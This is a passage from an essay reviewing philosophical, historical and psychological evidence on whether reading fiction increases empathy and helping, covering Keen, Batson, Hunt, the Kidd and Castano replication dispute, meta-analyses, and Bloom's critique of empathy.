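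Some critics go further than Keen and say that moving stories take the place of helping people. *The Argument over Empathy*, in Ploughshares, quotes one who says of narrative art, "It simulates empathy, so we believe it stimulates it." She calls the result a palliative that distracts people from real inequities. Showing this would require evidence that readers would have done more for others if they had not read the book. Keen's argument does not need such evidence, because on her account the feeling may simply end with the story.

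### Readers who stop, and readers who feel the wrong thing

Personal distress makes some readers close a book before the end. In 2006 Keen gave this as her reason for leaving distress out of her theory, since a reaction that stops people from reading seemed to have no place in an account of what reading does. She later decided that leaving it out was a mistake. Her 2018 chapter "Narrative and the Embodied Reader" treats distress as a genuine empathic response to a story and connects it with the debate about trigger warnings.

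She was right to change her mind, because distress affects both conduct and the evidence about conduct. Eric Stocks, a psychologist who has studied empathy, says that people who imagine themselves in a victim's place tend to catch the victim's emotion. When that emotion is unpleasant, they help only if there is no easier way to get rid of it, and a reader can always stop reading. Distress also skews readers' testimony, because the people who finish a painful novel and say that it moved them are those who could bear it. Those who gave up early are unlikely to join a discussion of the book.

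Other readers finish the book with feelings its author did not intend, which Keen calls empathic inaccuracy. Posner's reader who sides with the adulterers in *The Golden Bowl* may be an example. Keen at first dismissed such responses but now takes them seriously. In her essay on the subject, according to Hamilton College (2019), she blames neither the author nor the reader, and argues that literary education often disguises rules about the correct response as critical tact.

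Her tolerance makes sense in a theory of reading, but it creates a problem for anyone who prescribes novels to improve behavior. Even if empathy with characters did reliably lead to action, the author's humane intentions would not settle which character got the empathy. (Some authors also aim it deliberately at one group's sufferings, which bears on Bloom's complaint about bias.)

### Batson's hypothesis and invented people

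Defenders of novels often rely on the work of the social psychologist Daniel Batson. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he states his empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. The rival view is that people help only for their own sake, for instance to escape the discomfort of watching someone suffer or to feel pleased with themselves.

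One way to tell these motives apart is to let people escape. Those who only want relief from an unpleasant sight should leave if they can, while those who care about the victim should stay and help. Macmillan's *People Help When Either Empathy or the Cost of Not Helping Is High* summarizes a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues in which people low in empathy helped only if they would suffer by not helping, while people high in empathy helped regardless. Batson also cites a study by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which help brought a short-term benefit but could do harm in the long run. Participants who felt empathic concern helped less, which suggests they wanted the other person to be well and not only the satisfaction of helping.

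After 35 years of experiments, Batson considers the support for his hypothesis quite strong. Keen accepts the hypothesis for empathy with real people but holds that nobody has demonstrated it for empathy that comes from fiction, according to the publisher's summary of her book.

One reason for caution is that Batson's hypothesis concerns feeling *for* someone. In a discussion of his essay, he says he knows of no evidence that the other things people call empathy produce altruistic motivation, except when they lead to empathic concern. A reader who shares a character's terror may never feel that concern. But concern doesn't have to start from a shared feeling. Batson points out that we can feel it for an unconscious accident victim, so defenders of fiction might do better to talk about pitying characters than about sharing their feelings.

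People can feel concern for someone they only read about. In a 2005 experiment by Batson and colleagues, undergraduate women read an article, supposedly written for the local university newspaper, about a volunteer helping someone called Kayla recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a 3-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the readers' average concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. They felt least concern for the student, although they had rated her as the most like themselves. Batson takes this as support for his view that concern for strangers grows out of parental care. Keen has lectured on readers who insist on "relatable" characters, but these figures suggest that a sufferer need not resemble the reader to arouse concern, which is encouraging for novelists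 who write about unfamiliar lives. However, the article presented Kayla as real, and Batson reports only what the women felt, not whether they would have helped.

The harder problem is that the motive Batson describes is aimed at a particular person. He thinks of a motive as a force towards closing the gap between how things are and how one wants them to be. A reader of *Anna Karenina* may badly want Anna to be happy, but can only read on and hope. Batson's hypothesis does not predict how that reader will treat her own unhappy sister. For the novel to improve her conduct, her concern has to extend from Anna to real people.

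*Empathy, attitudes, and action* (Batson, Chang and colleagues, 2002) tested whether concern can spread in this way. Undergraduates listened to an interview with a convicted heroin addict and dealer, then recommended how much Student Senate money should go to an agency that helped drug addicts but would not help him. Students led to feel empathy for him allocated more money to the agency and reported more positive attitudes towards addicts. In a further condition the addict was fictional, and empathy increased the students' generosity only "marginally", a word psychologists usually use for a difference that falls just short of the normal standard for ruling out chance.

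This is the closest thing to a direct answer, and it is a tentative yes. Concern for an invented person may spread to real people with the same trouble, though the evidence is weaker than for concern about a real person. The students were also spending the Senate's money, so giving cost them nothing. And they decided after the interview, when a suitable agency had already been presented to them, whereas people who finish a novel about addiction usually have to find one themselves.

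### Did novels help to create human rights?

Defenders can also point to history, where the supposed effects are much larger. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt argues that eighteenth-century novels helped make human rights thinkable. Novels such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), told largely through a servant's letters, showed readers the inner life of a person many of them would have ordered about. In her account, readers learned to imagine that people outside their own family, faith or nation had inner lives like theirs, which made it easier to believe that all people had rights. Hunt calls this "imagined empathy" in a passage that Bennett quotes in *The Rise of the Novel and Human Rights*. She also gives some of the credit to accounts of torture, which she thinks changed how people saw pain.

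The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), his history of the decline of violence. Queen Mary University of London's *Does novel-reading enhance empathy?* lists him with Hunt and Nussbaum as new champions of the idea that reading can change the world, and quotes his complaint that literary theorists find the idea "too sentimental, too Oprah".

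The historical argument avoids one of Keen's objections because it does not depend on documented acts by particular readers. If novels made each reader only a little less willing to watch a public flogging, no one would have noticed the change in any one reader, but over fifty years it might have shifted what a whole country would tolerate. This is hard to test, because there is only one eighteenth-century Europe to study, and much besides its reading was changing.

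Keen reports that many people in eighteenth-century England saw the novel as a frivolous French import that would corrupt the young, and that every later period had both champions and critics of readers' emotions. She is particularly doubtful about Victorian fiction, where readers often seem to pity a poor child without then doing anything in particular. Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* is the obvious exception, but one exception is not evidence of what novels usually do.

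Later researchers have tried to measure the change in values by counting words and themes in old texts. Martins and Baumard report in *How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences and Feelings in History?* that prosocial values, roughly those of cooperation and care for others, were rising in plays before both the English and the French revolutions, and that living standards predicted the rise. The English revolutions took place in the seventeenth century, decades before *Pamela*, so if values on the English stage were already changing by then, the change began without the novels Hunt has in mind.

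Prosperity is also a rival explanation for the trend itself. *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust in European history* summarizes modernization theory, which holds that people care more about freedom, autonomy and cooperation once they can take survival for granted. Surveys have found a persistent association between economic development and democratic values, though large surveys go back only to the 1970s. On this view, Europeans would have become more humane as they grew richer, even without Richardson's novels, and their taste in fiction would have changed as a result.

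But the way these studies use fiction prevents them from ruling out its influence. *Reproductive Strategies and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe*, which analyzes 847 plays from 1550 to 1800, openly assumes that the tenderness in a play reflects its audience's own feelings. That may be reasonable, but a researcher who starts from this assumption cannot discover that plays changed their audiences. Prosperity may also have had some of its effect through books, since richer people can afford to learn to read and to buy novels. To separate the effects of prosperity and fiction, historians would need places where novels became popular without prosperity, or where people grew rich but kept reading sermons instead of novels.

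Hunt's argument could still be right, but it is a poor basis for recommending novels to anyone now. Readers of *Pamela* may have been reading about a servant's inner life for the first time. Today's readers have already read about many characters' inner lives, so one more may add little.

### Slow effects, teachers and attention

One reply to Keen is that she is looking for the wrong kind of effect, because thirty years of reading novels may do a good deal even if a single novel does very little. openDemocracy's *literature empathy and moral imagination* presents this as Nussbaum's view, describing empathy as something we practice and literature as helping us flex the muscles. Keen does not reject this possibility. She ends her book with twenty-seven hypotheses about narrative empathy for others to develop or test, and in *Narrative Empathy* she proposes following groups of real readers over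 a long period.

Until someone runs a long-term study, the comparison with exercise is hard to assess. If William James was right about habit, the comparison doesn't favor fiction's defenders, because novel readers practice feeling without acting. A long-term study would also have to account for the self-selection that weakened Posner's comparisons.

Keen puts more hope in teachers. She writes in the 2022 afterword that there is "nothing automatic" linking narrative empathy with altruistic action, and that books "won't do it alone". The afterword is for a collection of essays by teachers who use young adult fiction to interest students in climate change. She praises them for taking extra steps, such as using factual accounts alongside the novels, having students take on roles, or sending them outside to look closely at nature before they write haiku. In Miller's article she says that the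 good effects people credit to stories come largely from empathy between real people, and that students need a person "to guide and inspire them".

This is a sensible account of how the gap might close. Unlike a character, a teacher can ask readers to help someone real and tell them where to send money. A film campaign may have done something similar. In a 1997 article, Batson and colleagues mention that in its first weekend *Free Willy*, a family film about a captive whale, prompted 40,000 telephone calls about joining a campaign to protect whales. The calls are documented action after a work of fiction, although telephoning is easy and nobody reports how many callers joined. As with the teacher's request, viewers had real animals to help and a campaign through which to help them.

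Bringing in a teacher changes the claim, however. If students act because someone they trust has urged them to, the novel may only be a pleasant way to start the lesson. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer used a philosophy article and a discussion, without a novel, to get students to buy less meat. To find out what fiction adds, a school could give one class a novel about a flood and another a good report on the same flood, hold the same discussion in both, and then ask for volunteers to fill sandbags.

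The reply closest to Nussbaum's own view is that novels change what readers notice. A year after spending 400 pages with a lonely widow, a reader may see that her neighbor has stopped opening the curtains, and knock on the door. She might not connect the visit with the book, and a researcher who counted her good deeds in the week after she finished it would miss the effect. Keen's argument about fictionality has less force here, because the reader needs only to recognize a real person in a similar situation, not to have a duty towards the character. This would also fit what Keen's students said, that novels about distant places had affected how they behaved at home. They may have been flattering themselves, which a researcher could check by asking their families.

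## What experiments show about fiction, understanding others and helping

Psychologists have mostly given people a short text and taken a measurement in the same session. This is quicker than finding out whether a novel makes people visit lonely neighbors a year later, which would require following a great many readers for a long time.

Some of these measures come much closer to conduct than others. Tests of whether people can tell what someone is feeling from a photograph are the most distant. Questionnaires about people's own empathy are a little closer, followed by questions about what they would do for others. Records of what people actually do, such as helping a stranger or giving away money, are the closest. Most of the evidence comes from photograph tests and questionnaires, and very little from records of helping or giving.

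### Reading feelings from photographs

The best-known experiments are by David Kidd and Emanuele Castano, psychologists who were then at the New School in New York. *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (Kidd and Castano, 2013), published in *Science*, reports five experiments with participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read a short text, except in two of the experiments, where some were assigned to read nothing.

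The literary texts were stories by writers such as Chekhov, Don DeLillo and Alice Munro, and the openings of recent novels that were National Book Award finalists. The popular texts included the openings of Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl* and a Danielle Steel novel, and older stories by Dashiell Hammett and Robert Heinlein.

The main test was Reading the Mind in the Eyes, which has 36 photographs showing only an actor's eyes. For each photograph, participants pick one of four words to describe what the person is feeling. For one, the choices are "irritated", "comforting", "bored" and "playful", and the right answer is "playful". Kidd and Castano also used a test with whole faces and the Yoni task, in which people use a cartoon face's gaze and expression to work out which of four surrounding pictures it likes or is thinking about.

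In all five experiments, the people who had read literary fiction did better at recognizing feelings. According to The New School (2013), the other groups did not differ from one another. Kidd and Castano attributed the better scores to literary fiction's complicated characters, whose inner lives readers have to work out, as they do with people in real life. They claimed only a temporary improvement, and it was small. In the fifth and largest experiment, readers of literary fiction scored 1.25 points higher than readers of popular fiction on a 36-point test.

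The first experiment compared fiction with magazine articles about the potato, bamboo and the world's most common bird. Kidd and Castano chose these articles to separate the effect of reading about people from the effect of reading something well written. But because the articles weren't about people, a memoir might have worked as well as a Chekhov story.

Several of the experiments were also small, and the results could depend on which data the researchers left out. In the fourth, they recruited 106 people and analyzed data from 72, after removing those who had read too fast, had taken part before or had made too many errors on control questions. In the second, they left the happy faces out of the score because answers to them did not fit with the rest. Each choice is defensible, and leaving out the happy faces had a precedent, but the more such choices researchers have, the more likely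 they are to find a difference by chance.

Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, also noted that most of Kidd and Castano's comparisons between literary and popular fiction fell very close to the usual threshold for ruling out chance. If an effect is real and the studies are large enough, many of the results should pass that threshold by a wide margin. Van Kuijk and colleagues concluded that these results alone were inadequate evidence of an effect.

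### Attempts to repeat the result

Three research groups jointly tried to repeat the finding with 792 people, who were randomly assigned to read literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Panero and colleagues reported in *Does Reading a Single Passage of Literary Fiction Really Improve Theory of Mind?* (2016) that the readers of literary fiction did no better on the eyes test than any other group. Samur, Tops and Koole then ran four more experiments with 1,006 people, using the same literary texts and test, and also reported no effect in *Does a Single Session of Reading Literary Fiction Prime Enhanced Mentalising Performance?* (2017).

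The Social Sciences Replication Project made a third attempt to replicate Kidd and Castano's experiment. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports the project's results for 21 experiments from those two journals. Thirteen replicated, but Kidd and Castano's did not, even after the project collected more data following a failed first round.

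Kidd and Castano replied that Panero and colleagues had not repeated the method properly. They said the replication included people who had not really read the texts and others who had skipped a test of reading habits, and that its assignment of participants was not properly random. Van Kuijk and colleagues report that when Kidd and Castano removed the people they objected to, readers of literary fiction did score higher than readers of popular fiction. Panero and colleagues answered in *No Support for the Claim That Literary Fiction Uniquely and Immediately Improves* (2017) that even this reanalysis did not reproduce the original pattern of results. Both statements can be true, because the original claim was that literary fiction beat popular fiction, nonfiction and no reading.

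The strongest evidence on Kidd and Castano's side comes from van Kuijk and colleagues themselves, who had been skeptical. They repeated the literary and popular parts of the fifth experiment and analyzed the results of 393 people. Those who had read literary fiction scored 27.7 on the eyes test and the others 26.2, a slightly larger gap than in the original. (The participants picked one of six identically described online tasks, which is close to random assignment but not the same.)

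But the research team had already analyzed the same data in an earlier Dutch article and found no effect. The main difference was in how the two articles removed people who skimmed. The Dutch article left out anyone who had spent less than 30 seconds on any page, while the later one left out only people who *averaged* less than 30 seconds a page. The pages were about 1,200 words long, so a person who took 30 seconds would have been reading 2,400 words a minute, roughly nine times as fast as the average reader of the literary stories. Van Kuijk and colleagues admit that the stricter rule is arguably the better one. If the stories improved people's scores, removing more of the people who hadn't read them should, if anything, have made the effect easier to see.

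Kidd and Castano also retested their own claim, this time registering their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from adjusting the analysis once they have seen the results. In *Reading Literary Fiction and Theory of Mind* (2019), they report one success and two failures that they consider uninformative. They also measured how much weight people gave to a person's intentions when judging what that person had done. Literary fiction increased this weight in one experiment, made no clear difference in another, and reduced it in the third.

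FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists four failed replications, one mixed result and one success. The success and one of the failures are two analyses of the same Dutch team's data, so the count is slightly misleading. Van Kuijk and colleagues combined their own experiment with the original ones and the other comparable replications, and put the average advantage of literary over popular fiction at 0.79 points out of 36. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from slightly below zero to 1.66. A small benefit is possible, but this evidence is too weak to justify choosing literary over popular fiction for a class.

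Scores on the eyes test depend heavily on vocabulary, because participants have to know the four words as well as read the eyes. A story in demanding prose might therefore raise scores by getting people to think harder about words. Like every test of theory of mind, it also doesn't measure how people use the skill.

### What the experiments show when combined

A single experiment with a few dozen people can easily miss a small effect, so researchers combine the results of many experiments in a meta-analysis. They express each result in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. A standard deviation on the eyes test is a little over four points.

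*Fiction Reading Has a Small Positive Impact on Social Cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2018) combined 14 experiments in which people read fiction, nonfiction or nothing. The fiction readers did better on measures of empathy and theory of mind by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) combined five times as many experiments and reported almost the same advantage, 0.14, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.21. Currie is one of the four skeptics. An advantage of this size is about six-tenths of a point on the eyes test. A randomly chosen fiction reader would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 54 times in 100.

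Wimmer and colleagues also looked at each kind of outcome separately.

| What the experiments measured | Advantage of fiction readers, in standard deviations | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Theory of mind | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Moral thinking | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Judgments about other groups | 0.14 | −0.07 to 0.35 |
| Knowledge | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |

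Only the intervals for empathy and theory of mind exclude zero. The differences between the rows are small enough to be chance, so this does not prove that fiction affects only these two. But moral thinking, the outcome a defender of fiction would most like to see improve, has the lowest figure in the table. None of the categories covers helping or giving.

Wimmer and colleagues count the eyes test as a measure of empathy because they regard it as a test of recognizing emotions, which many psychologists treat as part of empathy. So some of the evidence in the "empathy" row is about identifying feelings rather than sharing them or caring about the person who has them.

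The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison group. People who read fiction were 0.23 standard deviations ahead of people who read nothing, but only 0.10 ahead of people who read nonfiction, so more than half of the benefit may come from reading of any kind. This supports Posner's suspicion that a memoir or a piece of journalism could do much of what defenders credit to novels, although the 0.10 lead over nonfiction is some evidence that fiction adds a little.

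Even 0.14 may be too high. The average effect was 0.18 in published experiments and 0.04 in unpublished ones, where the interval, from −0.11 to 0.18, includes zero. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and other checks for bias found no clear problem. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out the file-drawer problem, in which researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

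Published results are more likely to be exaggerated because the experiments were small, typically with about 50 people in each group. With groups that small, a difference has to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is almost three times the average effect of 0.14. Wimmer and colleagues calculate that a typical experiment had only an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of that average size. Any that did detect it must have overestimated it by chance, so a journal that prefers clear findings will publish too many exaggerated ones.

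### What people say about their own empathy

Unlike in the eyes test, people answering questionnaires report directly on what they feel. On the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, one of the most common questionnaires, they rate how often they take another person's point of view, feel concern for others, imagine themselves as characters in stories, and feel distressed in tense situations.

Concern and distress are very different tendencies, and a novel that raised both might have no effect on helping. The items about characters are even less suitable for measuring fiction's effects, because someone who has just enjoyed a story may report getting caught up in stories without having become more sympathetic to her colleagues. Researchers can avoid these problems by scoring each part of the questionnaire separately.

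People may also rate themselves in ways that make them look good. In Wimmer and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average benefit was 0.18 standard deviations when people rated themselves and 0.11 when they performed a task. The difference could be due to chance, but inflated self-ratings would produce the same pattern.

Bal and Veltkamp, in two Dutch experiments, were among the few researchers to measure empathy again after a delay. People read either fiction or newspaper reports and rated their own empathy over a week. Fiction readers who were not emotionally absorbed became less empathic in both experiments, and those who were deeply absorbed became more empathic in one.

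This result agrees with Nussbaum's view that reading done as a painful duty doesn't count, and it weakens the case for compulsory reading. But Bal and Veltkamp couldn't control who became absorbed in the story they were assigned. The absorbed readers may have differed from the bored ones to begin with, for instance in how readily they respond to anyone's troubles, real or invented.

### Promises, dropped pens and donations

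Psychologists have studied what readers do far less often than what they perceive or feel, partly because behavior takes more work to measure. A participant can complete the eyes test online in a few minutes, but a researcher who wants to see whether she helps someone usually has to bring her to a laboratory and stage an accident.

Dan Johnson, an American psychologist, studied whether absorption in a story is linked to empathy and helping in *Transportation into a Story Increases Empathy, Prosocial Behavior, and Perceptual Bias toward Fearful Expressions* (2012). His participants read a short story written to arouse compassion for its characters. The experimenter then dropped some pens, as if by accident, and noted who helped pick them up. Readers who had been more absorbed in the story reported more empathy and were more likely to help.

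Johnson's measure has two advantages. Nobody had to describe their own kindness, and the person who needed help had nothing to do with the story, so any effect had carried over from invented people to a real one. But his title claims more than he showed. Everyone read the story, and he compared more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones. Cooperative people may be more likely both to read attentively and to pick up pens. To find out whether the story made anyone more helpful, he would have needed a group who read something else. Picking up pens also takes very little effort, and the chance to do it came within minutes of reading.

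Donations are a better measure in one respect, since giving money away costs the giver something. *Engaging Charitable Giving*, by Eric Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May, describes four online experiments in which people read a philosophical argument for giving to charity, a story about a child whose life donations had improved, or both. Control groups read something dull, such as a passage from a school physics textbook.

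In their first experiment, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May asked people how much of an imaginary $10 they would donate. This measures only an intention, since no one had to give up real money. In the other three experiments, participants had a one-in-ten chance of winning a real $10 and decided beforehand how much they would donate. Across the experiments, people who had read the story or some of the arguments typically gave about a dollar more than the control groups.

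This is better evidence than Johnson's because the researchers chose who read what. It shows that a short text can make people somewhat more generous straight away, but it gives less support to fiction in particular. The story was close to a charity appeal, with a child in need whom donations had helped, and the participants then had a chance to donate. Few novels lead so directly to a request for money. Some of the arguments also worked about as well as the story, so a reader can apparently become more generous without a character to care about.

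Batson's experiment with the drug addict is the more direct test of whether concern for an invented person extends to real people, and the effect of empathy for the fictional addict was marginal. Together, these studies suggest that a moving story can produce a small, immediate increase in help that takes little effort, particularly when somebody asks for it. They provide very little evidence about whether reading *Middlemarch* makes someone more patient with a difficult colleague months later.

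### How small an effect on helping could be

Good studies of helping would have to be large, which helps explain why they are lacking. The following calculation illustrates the size needed, though one of its two starting figures is invented.

Suppose that reading a story raises empathy by 0.15 standard deviations, roughly what the meta-analyses found, and that each standard deviation of extra empathy raises helping by 0.2 standard deviations. The story would then raise helping, through empathy, by 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03 standard deviations. If 40 percent of people would have helped anyway, this would raise the figure to about 41.5 percent.

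Researchers usually want an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is then about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect size.

| Effect to be detected | Calculation | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (on empathy) | 15.7 ÷ 0.0225 | about 700 |
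| 0.03 (on helping) | 15.7 ÷ 0.0009 | about 17,400 |

The effect on helping is a fifth as large as the effect on empathy, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. An experiment would need two groups of 17,400, or almost 35,000 people. All 70 experiments in Wimmer and colleagues' meta-analysis had about 11,200 participants in total.

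So an ordinary laboratory study that finds no effect on helping is very weak evidence against Nussbaum. For the same reason, her supporters should be suspicious of positive results. If the true effect is anywhere near 0.03, a study of 100 people that reports a clear increase in helping probably got that result by chance or measured something else.

The figure of 0.03 covers only the effect through empathy. A novel might also change what readers notice or make them aware of a problem, and those effects would be additional. On the other hand, the 0.2 might be too high. Empathic people could be more helpful partly because of how their parents raised them, in which case a small increase in empathy would do less than the comparison between people suggests. Some stories may have a much larger effect than the average one, especially on readers who are ready for them.

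An extra 1.5 helpers in every 100 would matter if millions of people read the book, and reading costs little. That is a respectable argument for a public library, but a much weaker one for reserving time for novels in a law degree, where students could spend that time on supervised work with real clients.

### Half an hour and a lifetime

Most defenders of fiction never claimed that reading a short story for half an hour would change anyone. Panero and her co-authors tested people straight after reading, and she told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2016) that reading literary fiction throughout one's life might still improve theory of mind "slowly and incrementally".

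The combined experiments cannot settle whether reading works as practice. If it does, reading more should help more. Across all of Wimmer and colleagues' comparisons, longer texts had no larger effects than shorter ones, which counts slightly against the idea. But this is a poor test, because few of the experiments used anything as long as a novel. In half of the comparisons, the text was between 1,500 and 6,000 words long, the length of a short story or a chapter.

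Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the immediate effect of a story may come from putting people in the mood to think about minds, rather than from improving their skill at it. That would explain why a single story can raise scores in adults who have been reading faces all their lives. It would also mean that the benefit could wear off before the reader met anyone who needed help.

To study long-term reading, psychologists have mostly compared people who read a lot with people who read little. They often measure reading with the Author Recognition Test, in which people pick out the real authors from a list that also contains false names. Unlike a direct question, the test detects exaggeration, but someone can recognize Tolstoy's name without having read *Anna Karenina*.

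Mumper and Gerrig combined 30 such studies in 2017. The results are correlations, which run from 0 when two things are unrelated to 1 when they go perfectly together. According to Wimmer and colleagues, the correlation with fiction reading was .07 for empathy and .21 for theory of mind, compared with .05 and .09 for nonfiction. Wimmer and colleagues' own second meta-analysis covered 114 studies and more than 30,000 people. The overall correlation between reading fiction and mental abilities of all kinds was .16, with an interval from .13 to .19. It was .11 for empathy (.08 to .15), .09 for theory of mind (.04 to .13) and .08 for moral thinking, where the interval just included zero.

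People who read more fiction are therefore slightly better, on average, at understanding others. But the correlation with verbal ability was much higher, at .43, and the correlation with general mental ability was .26. This suggests that fiction may do nothing for empathy. People who are good with words may read more novels because they enjoy them more, and may also do better on a test in which they choose between "irritated" and "playful". It could also be that people who are already curious about others are more likely to pick up novels, or education might increase both reading and test scores. The correlations in the meta-analysis are not adjusted for such factors, and Wimmer and colleagues say that reading may not be the cause.

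Reading fiction correlates more strongly with understanding others than reading nonfiction does. This is a point in fiction's favor, because a general love of words should lead people to both. It isn't decisive, since people who are interested in others would probably choose novels over nonfiction that isn't about people. The link also doesn't always appear. Wimmer, Currie and Friend (2021), in *Testing Correlates of Lifetime Exposure to Print Fiction Following a Multi-Method Approach*, tested 150 university students in a laboratory and found no evidence that those who had read more fiction were better at social or moral thinking.

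A correlation of .11 corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.2 standard deviations between heavier and lighter readers. In the experiments, the estimated effect of a single text on empathy is 0.16. If the effects of separate stories lasted and added up, people who had read hundreds of novels should score much higher than people who had read a few, but they score only slightly higher. Tests like Author Recognition are crude and will hide part of the gap, but probably not most of it. More likely, the effect of each story fades, or readers gain little after the first few stories.

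Only a long experiment could show which way the causation runs. The randomized study in *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes* (Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lasted four weeks, which is long for this field but very short compared with a lifetime of reading. Researchers can't make one group of people read novels for thirty years and forbid another group to read them. A city could run a more modest experiment by offering free books and places in a reading group, then choosing among applicants by lottery if there were more applicants than places. A few years later, researchers could ask the applicants' families and colleagues how the applicants had behaved, and compare those who won places with those who didn't.

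## Bloom's argument that empathy is biased, applied to fiction

Experiments suggest that reading fiction may make people slightly more empathic, which defenders of fiction usually count in its favor. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy is a poor guide to what we ought to do. If he is right, fiction that strengthens empathy may not improve readers' conduct, and could make it worse.

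### What Bloom opposes and what he favors

Bloom uses "empathy" strictly, to mean "the act of coming to experience the world as you think someone else does". He says he wrote the book because he is in favor of kindness, love and compassion. He sets theory of mind aside because, like Posner, he thinks that understanding other people is amoral.

Bloom wants people to act on compassion guided by reasoning. He uses "compassion" to mean roughly what Batson calls empathic concern. Garrison Institute's *Does Reading Fiction Make You a Better Person?* (2017) quotes Bloom's example of a child afraid of a thunderstorm. An adult can pick her up and comfort her without feeling any of her fear.

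In a lecture published as Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom gives two reasons for preferring compassion to empathy. The first is that compassion is easier to sustain. He cites research by the neuroscientist Tania Singer and the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, who found that sharing other people's pain exhausts helpers, while compassion invigorates them and leads to more helping. The second is that people can feel compassion for a whole population, including people not yet born, whereas empathy needs a specific person. Bloom allows that this "could be an imagined person", which would include a character in a novel.

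### Empathy as a spotlight

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows up whatever it points at and leaves the rest in the dark. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are more willing to help someone they empathize with.
2. Empathy picks out particular people, usually one at a time.
3. It comes more easily for people who are close to us, attractive, similar to us or on our side.
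4. It ignores numbers. Nobody feels a thousand times worse about a thousand deaths than about one.
5. Making people more empathic therefore directs more help to whoever is in the light, and they may not be the people who need it most.

Bloom illustrates this with an imaginary vaccine program. A little girl falls ill after her injection and dies, and everyone feels for her and her family. The program may have saved many other children, but nobody knows which ones, so there is no one to empathize with. Bloom expects the city to shut the program down. He thinks something similar happened in Massachusetts, where a prisoner named Willie Horton committed an assault and a rape while on temporary release. The state ended the release program, although analyses at the time suggested that it was reducing violent crime.

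Empathy can also make people more aggressive on a victim's behalf. Bloom and his student Nick Stagnaro told people about an imaginary atrocity in which kidnappers abroad tortured and killed journalists, then asked how the American government should respond, with options ranging from doing nothing to a ground invasion. People who scored higher on an empathy test favored harsher retaliation. This is only a correlation, but it fits the way politicians tell stories about victims to win support for a war.

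The argument is strongest when helping one person means not helping another. A man who sends $20 to a child in a photograph, and would otherwise have spent it on lunch, has not taken it from a needier child. Bloom replies that empathy can do harm even then. Tourists who give money to child beggars may be supporting the criminals who enslave and maim the children. But most gifts don't do this kind of harm, so a defender of empathy can accept that it is biased and still say it does more good than harm.

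### The waiting list and the little girl

Bloom takes one of his best examples from Batson, whose research defenders of fiction also use. In 1995 Batson and colleagues published an experiment about Sheri Summers, a dying girl on a waiting list for a treatment that would ease her pain. Participants could move her up the list, ahead of children who had waited longer or were in greater need. Most did not move her, but those whom the researchers had led to imagine Sheri's feelings were significantly more likely to do so.

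In a companion experiment, participants assigned other people to tasks, and empathy again led some of them to favor one person. These participants agreed with the others that such favoritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy had apparently given them a motive to act against their idea of fairness without changing that idea.

The experiment shows that caring about one person can lead to injustice, but it is less clear that empathy in Bloom's sense is the cause. Batson uses "empathy" to mean sympathy, compassion and tenderness, which Bloom recommends. Participants who imagined Sheri's feelings probably felt sorry for her, whether or not they shared her pain. Bloom can answer that he favors compassion only when reasoning guides it. But if reasoning can keep compassion fair, it might also keep empathy fair.

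In the other experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to complete a survey about technology. Each person then received a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, while others had a photograph and a short description of one girl. Half of the participants first read a brief lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The average donations were as follows.

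| What the letter described | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| One little girl | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics about hunger | $1.17 | $1.26 |

Without the lesson, participants gave more than twice as much to the girl as to the people in the statistics. The lesson made donations more consistent, but only by halving gifts to the girl, while gifts to the people in the statistics hardly changed. The Psychologist reported Small and her co-authors' comment that insight here "seems to breed callousness". The result is awkward for Bloom, who wants reasoning to direct people's generosity to where it is most useful.

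The experiment also did not clearly show that stronger feelings explained the larger gifts. People who read about the girl did not report being significantly more upset, sympathetic or touched than people who read the statistics. But among those who read about her without the lesson, feelings correlated more strongly with donations (.55, compared with .33 to .39 in the other groups).

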